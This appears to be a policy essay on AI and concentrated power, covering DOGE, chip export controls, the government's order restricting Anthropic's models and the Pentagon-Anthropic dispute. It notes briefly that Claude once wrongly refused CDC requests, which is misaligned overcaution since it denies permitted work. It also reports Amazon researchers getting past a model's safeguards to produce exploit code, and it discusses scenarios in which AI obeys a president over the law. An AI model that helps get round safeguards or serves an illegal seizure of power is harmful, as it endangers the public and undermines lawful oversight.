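President Trump established the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on January 20, 2025. The order renamed an existing technology unit the U.S. DOGE Service and created a temporary organization to work across the government. Elon Musk led the effort in its early months. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, identified 206 people who held DOGE positions within the president's executive office through January 2026, according to MeriTalk.

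Musk's small DOGE team went through sensitive databases, canceled contracts and pushed for mass layoffs (The Fiscal Times, *DOGE Is Officially Done*, 2026). Bogardus and Waldman report in *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (2026) that DOGE caused thousands of federal employees to leave and voided billions of dollars in contracts.

The best-documented abuses involve data. On October 20, 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had broken federal privacy law by giving DOGE staff access to employment records. The records covered tens of millions of past, present and aspiring federal workers. According to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026), Cote found no support in the record for the claim that a modernization program had prompted the access. Earlier modernization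 efforts had not required this kind of personal information.

Auditors have learned less about other agencies. The GAO spent 18 months examining DOGE teams at six of them and found that the teams had access to more than 23 systems at four of the six. It could not determine how much the teams could see or change. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reported that the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not respond to the GAO's requests. The other four agencies provided incomplete information, and a lawyer for one questioned the GAO's authority to conduct the audit.

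There is less evidence about DOGE's use of AI. Salvaggio wrote that its staff had begun "data mining" veterans' benefit records, but that phrase can cover anything from a simple search to machine learning. The clearest case concerns canceled humanities grants. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reported that DOGE staff had described using ChatGPT and diversity-related keywords to make the cuts. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* says that plaintiffs suing over the cancellations asked for judgment in March 2026, using depositions and records that described DOGE's role. In May a judge ruled that DOGE's mass termination of grants was unlawful and said that DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics.

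This fits part of Salvaggio's account, since a chatbot helped a few outsiders overrule better-informed decisions by others. But people at DOGE decided what to look for and could have canceled grants with a keyword search alone. The chatbot also did not take over the work of the officials who had awarded the grants.

Federal agencies had also been adopting AI without DOGE. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that they more than doubled their use of it between 2023 and 2024. An agency's use of AI is therefore weak evidence of a plan to weaken democracy.

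### What remained by late 2026

In November 2025, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that DOGE "doesn't exist" as a centralized entity, though two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that it was still active. Kupor also wrote, in a post quoted by ClearanceJobs, that agencies would "institutionalize" its changes. DOGE's temporary organization expired on July 4, 2026.

The renamed U.S. DOGE Service did not expire with the temporary organization. Cote held that the expiry made OPM less likely to repeat its conduct but did not rule it out, because the executive order's other provisions remained in force. By then many DOGE staff had left the government, and OPM had withdrawn their access to its databases. Cote has not yet decided on a remedy. The workers who sued want the government to delete any data DOGE extracted.

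Other effects will be harder to undo. A court can order an agency to restore a grant or delete a file, but it can't easily restore the experience of people who have found other jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Social Security Administration had reorganized its staff to make up for front-line losses, that federal workers still feared retaliation and that several Trump administration officials had started similar initiatives.

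### Two meanings of "coup"

| | Forethought | Salvaggio |
|---|---|---|
| AI required | Better than top experts at the work that decides who holds power | Plausible enough to justify removing officials |
| Main actors | Heads of state, military officers and leaders of AI companies | The Trump administration, DOGE and technology companies |
| Speed | Gradual backsliding or a sudden seizure | Weeks or months, one agency after another |
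| Legality | Often legal preparations, then an illegal seizure | Legal gray areas that courts may be slow to examine |
| Reversibility | Possibly permanent | Slow and difficult |

The lists of actors overlap in the case of Musk, who controlled the AI company xAI while he led DOGE. Holding both positions gave him an unusual combination of public and private power, but it does not show that he intended to seize control of the state.

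The word "coup" suits Forethought's scenarios better than it suits DOGE, because the scenarios end with someone taking power illegally. Trump won an election and created DOGE by executive order. Judges later found that the government had broken the law, but governments often lose such cases without having staged a coup. Salvaggio's strongest point concerns Congress's constitutional power over federal spending. Officials take over some of that power when they cancel programs that Congress has approved. Salvaggio wrote that one sign of a completed coup would be an automated system in charge of federal spending, but neither the rulings nor the audits describe such a system.

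The motives Forethought describes are easy to believe, but its account depends on technology that doesn't yet exist. Most of the events in Salvaggio's account did happen, and his difficulty is in establishing the motives behind them. Cote's ruling supports him by casting doubt on the official reason for one set of actions, but it doesn't show what the real reason was. DOGE's staff may have wanted to cut spending quickly and cared little about privacy. Salvaggio also expected badly built AI to cause a national crisis, and the later rulings and audits don't record one.

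He did say that his forecast assumed a passive public, an obedient bureaucracy and a Congress that did nothing. But federal workers and historians sued, judges ruled against the government, and members of Congress asked for audits. The response came too late to prevent most of the cuts, but it shows that courts and unions still had some power over a small group that moved fast.

### Whether replacing civil servants is an early step

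One of Forethought's scenarios closely resembles what Salvaggio feared. A popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch and demands that they put presidential orders first, with only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the president goes ahead and the courts allow it.

DOGE carried out only part of this. Thousands of people left, including some who might have refused an illegal order. But there is no public evidence that AI took over most of their work, or that any government system followed the president's wishes over the law. Dismissing officials without replacing them can even make it harder to seize power, because an understaffed government has fewer people to watch opponents and enforce decrees. Rulers can also replace independent officials with loyal people, as many have done without AI.

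The departures become more dangerous if capable AI arrives before the government rebuilds its staff. A president could then fill the empty positions with AI systems and face less resistance than if experienced officials still held them. Nobody would have to prove that the AI was better than the officials, because they would already be gone. The sequence Salvaggio described, in which officials leave first and AI arrives later, could lead to Forethought's scenario even if nobody at DOGE intended it.

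The GAO's experience may matter more than the number of departures, because Forethought relies on legislators and auditors to discover whom government AI obeys. They would need to see the system's instructions, its records and the list of people who can change them. At the six agencies it examined, the GAO could not even establish what DOGE's human staff had been able to do.

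## Computing power: a source of private control and a means of public control

Auditors would have less trouble finding the machines that train frontier models than the GAO had tracing DOGE's access to databases. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the largest of these machines cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a medium-sized city.

Some AI safety researchers therefore want governments to control AI by controlling compute. This could work only because few companies supply compute, and AI Now objects to that concentration. The United States has applied this idea by limiting exports of AI chips, and in June 2026 it briefly extended the limits to two AI models.

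### How a chip reaches an AI developer

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no chip factory. Its lead depends partly on CUDA, the software programmers use to control its chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and full of bugs. The group expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

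A factory uses a lithography machine to print the chip's design onto silicon with light. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. ASML spent about two decades developing them with specialized suppliers, so a competitor can't catch up by hiring a few of its engineers. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell these machines to China.

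The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates Nvidia's chips. An advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and its engineers need years of practice before enough of the chips it makes work. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. This memory is in short supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

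Finally, cloud companies and a few AI developers install the chips in data centers. The size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so hardly anyone else can afford to compete. Even Anthropic uses SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, although SpaceX also owns the rival developer xAI.

A government that controls one stage can restrict every stage after it. The United States also does this abroad by applying its rules to chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

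### Harm or opportunity

*Computational Power and AI* (Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West, AI Now, 2023) treats the concentration of compute as the harm. It identifies six regulatory agencies that were investigating such concentration or had recently done so (AI Now, on the website of the Ford Foundation, one of its funders). West has since said of developers' dependence on a few companies that "there really isn't a path out of it" (AI Now Institute, *How Big Tech is co-opting the rising stars of artificial intelligence*). On this view, the remedy is to break up the concentration, for example by separating cloud companies from AI developers.

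*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that the same concentration gives governments an opportunity. Data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because people can copy them almost for free, whereas chips are physical objects. Officials can detect a large training run because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and they can exclude a developer by stopping chip deliveries. They can also measure computing power, so rules can set thresholds that inspectors can check. Officials have few companies to supervise, because a handful dominate chip design, lithography and fabrication.

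Governments could use these properties to see who can train powerful models, steer compute toward projects they favor, and enforce bans. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry, mandatory reports on training runs, and hardware that officials could restrict remotely. The 19 authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable. Several worked at OpenAI, which such measures would affect.

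Sastry and colleagues also warn that compute controls could threaten privacy, expose commercial and strategic secrets, and concentrate power. The controls might also fail if developers learn to do more with fewer chips, if a small specialized model turns out to be dangerous, or if the targeted countries build their own supply chains. The suggested guardrails include leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing the controls periodically, requiring officials to follow fair procedures, and limiting the controls to risks that governments have to address before harm occurs. However, a government can ignore guardrails it set for itself.

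The two views conflict most directly over what should happen to the supply chain. If 20 companies in ten countries made advanced chips, AI developers would have a real choice of supplier, but American officials would need ten governments to cooperate. A government that relies on export controls therefore has a reason to keep the supply chain concentrated.

### American controls on chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licenses to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. It expanded the rules a year later (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Since November 2023 the rules have also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, which BIS confirmed in May 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered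 Entities*, 2026).

Policy on chip sales to China has changed several times under President Trump. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within the export limits, and three months later it allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers and pay the United States 25% of the proceeds. The payment gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it restricts on security grounds.

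The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the details in January, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now decides case by case whether to license chips up to about the level of the H200, provided that an independent American laboratory tests them and that the sales don't delay American orders. A company may ship at most half as many units of a product to China as it ships to American customers. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licenses for more powerful chips.

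Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the third quarter of 2026 and has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Even at an assumed price of $25,000 each, that is fewer than 100,000 chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028.

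Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop this, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule requires exporters to get a license if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

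BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so the calculation is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

That is a low limit for companies that train frontier models, since the largest data centers contain more than a hundred times as many chips.

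The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because smugglers might send them on to China. However, qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs permission to buy chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without a license. In this case, public control increases the private concentration that AI Now objects to.

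Some members of Congress want export-controlled chips to verify their location, as Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act proposed in May 2025. One method is to have the chip exchange coded messages with a server at a known location. A signal in a fiber-optic cable travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. This could detect a chip smuggled from Malaysia to China, but not a Chinese company using a chip in Malaysia over the internet. If chips had to contact a server to keep working, whoever ran the server could switch them off.

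China remains far behind in computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which are older than the H200 but about as fast. In November 2026, Epoch AI put this at about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

Huawei can't easily close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which gives it roughly 200 times as much computing power in total. For 2028, it estimates 11 times the memory and nine times the computing power per gigabyte, or about 100 times the total. The controls probably explain part of this lead, since they cover advanced manufacturing equipment, but Huawei was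 already behind before they began.

### Countries without compute

Most countries don't take part in this contest. The United States has about three-quarters of the total computing performance in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and China has 15%.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu found that cloud companies offer AI chips for rent from data centers in only about 30 countries. They also looked at which country's company runs each data center and which country's company supplied its chips, because a government may have a data center on its territory and still depend on foreigners for everything inside it. Most of these countries rely on American or Chinese cloud companies and on American chips.

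A government can inspect and tax a data center in its territory and make it obey local privacy law. But if an American company owns the data center, the US government can give that company orders too. A country with no data centers has even less influence, because its hospitals and ministries have to send their data abroad and accept whatever terms they get. Neither Freedom House's scores nor American market shares measure this dependence.

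### From chips to models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive security work.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a license. His letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg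 Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The reasons remain disputed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. According to Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says that Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Amazon's role is awkward because it both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

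Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence in specific countries but restricted all foreign nationals. Export law covers the "release" of technology, such as handing over source code, but someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees only the answer. BIS had also previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government's best reply is that competitors can train their own models on large numbers of these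 answers, as Anthropic has complained. A legal technology company sued on June 23.

Four House members, two from each party, had already asked what evidence and laws the order relied on. They also asked whether other available models had the same abilities and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

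On June 26 Lutnick let the organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again and reserved the right to change the list at any time. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, help with testing them, and a share of its computing power.

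Sastry and colleagues considered trained models hard to control because people can copy them. That is true of open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall once thousands of people have downloaded them. But Fable 5's users could reach it only through servers, so the government could cut them all off by writing to one company. A company that keeps its model private to protect its profits or prevent misuse also makes the model easier for a government to control.

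The same power could stop the release of a dangerous model, and Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. But for four days one official, Lutnick, decided which organizations could use a model that, according to Anthropic, surpassed all but the best human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Forethought warns about this kind of selective access. Nothing suggests that Lutnick used this control to gain political power. The order lasted only 18 days, but it ended through negotiation, and Anthropic's promises to the government outlasted it.

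The November chip rule formally removed a Biden-era export category for models' trained parameters. Officials can still write to individual companies, and Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools" it can use if they don't voluntarily share their models before release. A private letter is harder for the public and Congress to scrutinize than a published rule.

### Public compute and shared control

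Narechania and Sitaraman propose government-owned computing power as an alternative to private clouds, but so far it exists only on a small scale. Britain's Isambard-AI, which fully opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about one-fifteenth of Horinger's estimated capacity. The US National Science Foundation's pilot program, launched in 2024, relies partly on computing time from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Meanwhile, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

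Machines of this size can help a university audit a company's model or train a small one. That lets more people check the companies, but they still depend on Nvidia and lack a frontier model. A public data center as large as Colossus 2 could do more good and more harm. Whoever allocated its chips could favor friendly researchers, and a president who controlled it would no longer need a private lab's cooperation to train a powerful model. Public compute therefore spreads power only if ministers can't decide who uses it, for example because an independent board allocates time on machines at several universities.

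Sharing control among countries would address a different problem, the dominance of one government. Sastry and colleagues mention a joint AI project and a system in which several parties must approve a risky training run. Suppose five governments each held a key to such a system. If any three keys were enough, three governments could approve a run over the objections of the other two. If all five were required, no group could misuse the system without the rest, but any one government could block a useful project or demand concessions for its consent. The country hosting the machines might also seize them and try to bypass the keys.

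Such an arrangement would shift some power from Washington, mostly to other governments. Their citizens would benefit only if they could hold those governments to account, and countries without a key would still depend on decisions made elsewhere. A joint project could also create the single dominant developer that Forethought considers especially dangerous. Vetoes over several projects would avoid that but would be harder to supervise. They would also require the United States to give up some control over a supply chain that it can now restrict largely on its own.

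## Anthropic against the Pentagon: one dispute and several accounts of power

The American government can restrict who gets advanced chips, but it buys frontier models from private companies, which can attach conditions to the sale. In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic's bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. When Anthropic refused, the government declared the company a security risk and told military contractors to stop dealing with it.

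Anthropic sued in two courts, and dozens of outside groups and individuals filed briefs. They all wrote about the same contract, emails and social media posts but disagreed about who was gaining too much power.

### The Pentagon's demand

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they had always ruled out the two disputed uses. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and had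 not treated these limits as a danger.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote to Pentagon officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. The company also argued that a promise to obey the law would do little to protect Americans from surveillance, because existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible.

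Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department, and he gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, because the department can't consistently consider Claude both too dangerous to use and too important to lose.

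Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives," would decide the fate of the armed forces.

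Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. In the memo, Michael called Anthropic hostile and the risk unacceptable. On March 4 he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### How much control Anthropic had

The charge that Anthropic wanted a veto depends on what the company could do. According to Lin's order, the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, nor could it change the model or switch it off once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Michael's memo had warned of possible "backdoors," but the government backed away from that claim in court.

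Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to either limit. If that is right, the company did ask for a say in particular operations, though only in the two categories it had excluded.

A developer has more influence over the next model than over the current one. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement rather than patch it like ordinary software, and it could train that replacement to refuse more requests. Something similar happened by accident in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warning of a "very real prospect of new red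 lines." The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it, so it would probably notice many such refusals. But if it rejected the new model, it would have to keep using an older one while rival armies moved ahead.

### Two laws and two courts

News reports of a victory and of a defeat for Anthropic are both correct. Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, as its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains. The company sued in both courts on March 9.

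The California case concerns a power Congress created after 2010 because it worried that foreign adversaries might tamper with the military's computer systems. Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26, and the government appealed on April 2. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, put that appeal on hold. On August 27 Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and exceeded the powers Congress had granted.

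The other case, which concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk.

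On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction was also still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

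For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, including those that contractors build for it, but it cannot order contractors to give up all their business with Anthropic. Lin also set aside the steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order. As MeriTalk points out, she did not require anyone to buy Claude.

### Why the judges disagreed

The law Lin applied defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other AI models, whose inner workings are also hard to understand. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin thought the government did not really fear sabotage, because it had threatened to compel Anthropic's services, kept negotiating after designating the company a supply chain risk, and later discussed using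 Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, in sensitive work.

The judges in Washington deferred more to the government. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the Pentagon could still worry that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas and Rao later formed the majority.

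Unpredictability alone cannot justify excluding Anthropic, since it would also justify excluding every other developer of frontier models. The government's better argument is that the buyer of an unpredictable product it cannot inspect has to trust the maker, so the maker's attitude matters more for AI than for trucks. But this reasoning could also justify excluding any supplier that publicly disagreed with the Pentagon. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

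Others share part of this concern. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

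### Five accounts of the same facts

Most outsiders who filed briefs supported Anthropic, including retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and several trade associations. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists only one brief for the government, from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a conservative think tank. The institute explained its position in O'Neill (2026), *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*.

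Two groups of civil liberties organizations filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology focused on surveillance in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and the attached brief. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and two allies focused on free speech in their *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026).

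Four human rights and technology groups backed neither side: the Abolitionist Law Center, Access Now, Tech Justice Law and the Center for Constitutional Rights. They summarized their argument in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026).

| | Cause | Culprit | Victims | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | A supplier's limits on lawful military work | Anthropic's executives | Troops, and the public whose elected leaders lose control | Insist on "all lawful uses" and exclude suppliers it cannot trust |
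| O’Neill | Private contracts that restrict a vital technology | AI companies that sell to the military but reserve a veto | Americans whose lives depend on the military | Leave decisions about war to accountable officials |
| ACLU and CDT | AI applied to vast stores of personal data under weak privacy laws | The Pentagon and other agencies | People in the United States whom agencies could track or profile | Strict limits on the government's use of AI |
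| FIRE et al. | Punishment of a company for its views | The Pentagon's leaders | Anthropic, then anyone else who disagrees with the government | Strike down the designation |
| Center for Constitutional Rights | AI that speeds up killing while people merely approve its choices | The Pentagon and Anthropic | Civilians in war zones and non-citizens in the United States | Hold both to human rights law and the laws of war |

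Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in both courts, in their personal capacities. The sanction they opposed could benefit their employers, which might win the contracts Anthropic lost. Google's interests are mixed, though, because it also owns at least 10% of Anthropic.

The Pentagon borrowed the language of technology companies' critics. Hegseth said he would not let "the ideological whims of Big Tech" hold the armed forces hostage, and his remark about "unelected tech executives" closely resembles the Future of Life Institute's warning about "unelected tech leaders" in its 2023 letter. AI Now also objects to private control over public decisions, but it wants to protect people on whom the government uses AI, whereas Hegseth wanted to remove a limit on what the government could do to them.

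ACLU and CDT explain why "lawful" covers so much. Federal agencies buy sensitive data about Americans from commercial brokers, and no statute stops them from buying information they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. If an agency bought the location records of a million phones, a few analysts could never go through them all, but an AI model might list everyone who went to a certain protest and then to a certain church. The agency could do this without breaking any statute, and Anthropic's refusal would be one of the few obstacles.

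FIRE et al. argue that the government retaliated against Anthropic for speaking in public, an argument Lin accepted. They also argue that Claude's refusals are themselves expression by the people who designed it. This second argument would protect Anthropic from Hegseth, but developers could also use it to challenge laws passed by Congress. For example, a company could object that a law requiring every model to refuse to help with a coup interfered with its speech.

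The groups that backed neither side think everyone else has chosen the wrong limits. They point out that Anthropic's limits allow mass surveillance of non-citizens and that the military was using Claude in its bombing of Iran. In their account, AI has cut the time needed to identify and strike a target from days or weeks to seconds, so the person who approves a strike can do little more than agree. They cite an estimate of more than 1,200 civilian deaths in Iran. That figure covers the whole bombing campaign, so it does not show how many people died because of AI. The argument about speed does not depend on that figure, because a human who has a few seconds to reject a target provides much less protection than "not fully autonomous" suggests.

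Anthropic's own record supports this criticism. In his memo, Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

No antitrust organization, including the Open Markets Institute, is on the D.C. Circuit's list of outside groups that filed briefs. Competition scholars would still recognize the problem, which is that a customer with few suppliers finds it hard to leave one. Toh and Mullins argued in October 2026 that the military's dependence on a few AI vendors is the root of the dispute.

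The court record partly supports them. The Pentagon called Claude an unacceptable risk but gave its own offices 180 days to remove it and required Anthropic to keep providing it in the meantime. Anthropic's clearance had taken 18 months, so a new supplier might not be able to take over classified work immediately. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos by mid-April, less than two months after the president ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

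But the Pentagon did have alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced it would supply the department. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater," though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

More suppliers would make it harder for any one company to dictate terms or sabotage the army, and Forethought recommends buying military AI from several of them. They would also make each company's refusal less effective. Suppose that a company has an even chance of refusing to help with some abuse. With one supplier, the chance that a refusal stops the abuse is 50%. With five suppliers who decide independently, all five would have to refuse, and the chance is

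0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%.

The real figure might be higher, because companies influence one another and their employees can organize together, or lower, because each company knows that a rival will take the contract. In either case, suppliers are less able to restrain the military when it depends on them less.

If the Pentagon had its own frontier model, this restraint would disappear, and only laws, independent auditors or staff willing to disobey could replace it.

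### Anthropic as a check on the government

Like the Watergate resignations, Anthropic's refusal alerted the public but did not stop the government, because the Pentagon needed only one supplier that would accept its terms.

The refusal was also an exercise of private power. Nobody elected Amodei, and voters cannot remove him. If one chief executive can withhold a vital technology to protect Americans from surveillance, another can withhold it to win a tax cut or help a favored candidate.

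On this half of the problem, O'Neill argues that constitutionally accountable officials should decide. That argument is strong for decisions about where to send troops, but weaker when the officials want to watch the voters who are supposed to hold them to account, because surveillance can make it harder to organize against them. After Lin's ruling, Thayer (2026) conceded for the institute, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that courts may review national security claims and that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. He still thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful uses.

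The Center for Constitutional Rights and its allies say that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon may decide for itself which AI-assisted attacks are safe or lawful, because the law binds both. That law is hard to enforce. A court can punish a war crime afterward, but it cannot review thousands of targets during a bombing campaign, and many of the facts will be secret.

The ACLU and CDT think Anthropic's stand matters because the law is inadequate. On that view, the company's power is easier to defend as temporary than as permanent. If Congress required agencies to get a warrant before buying location data, Americans would depend less on a particular chief executive's scruples.

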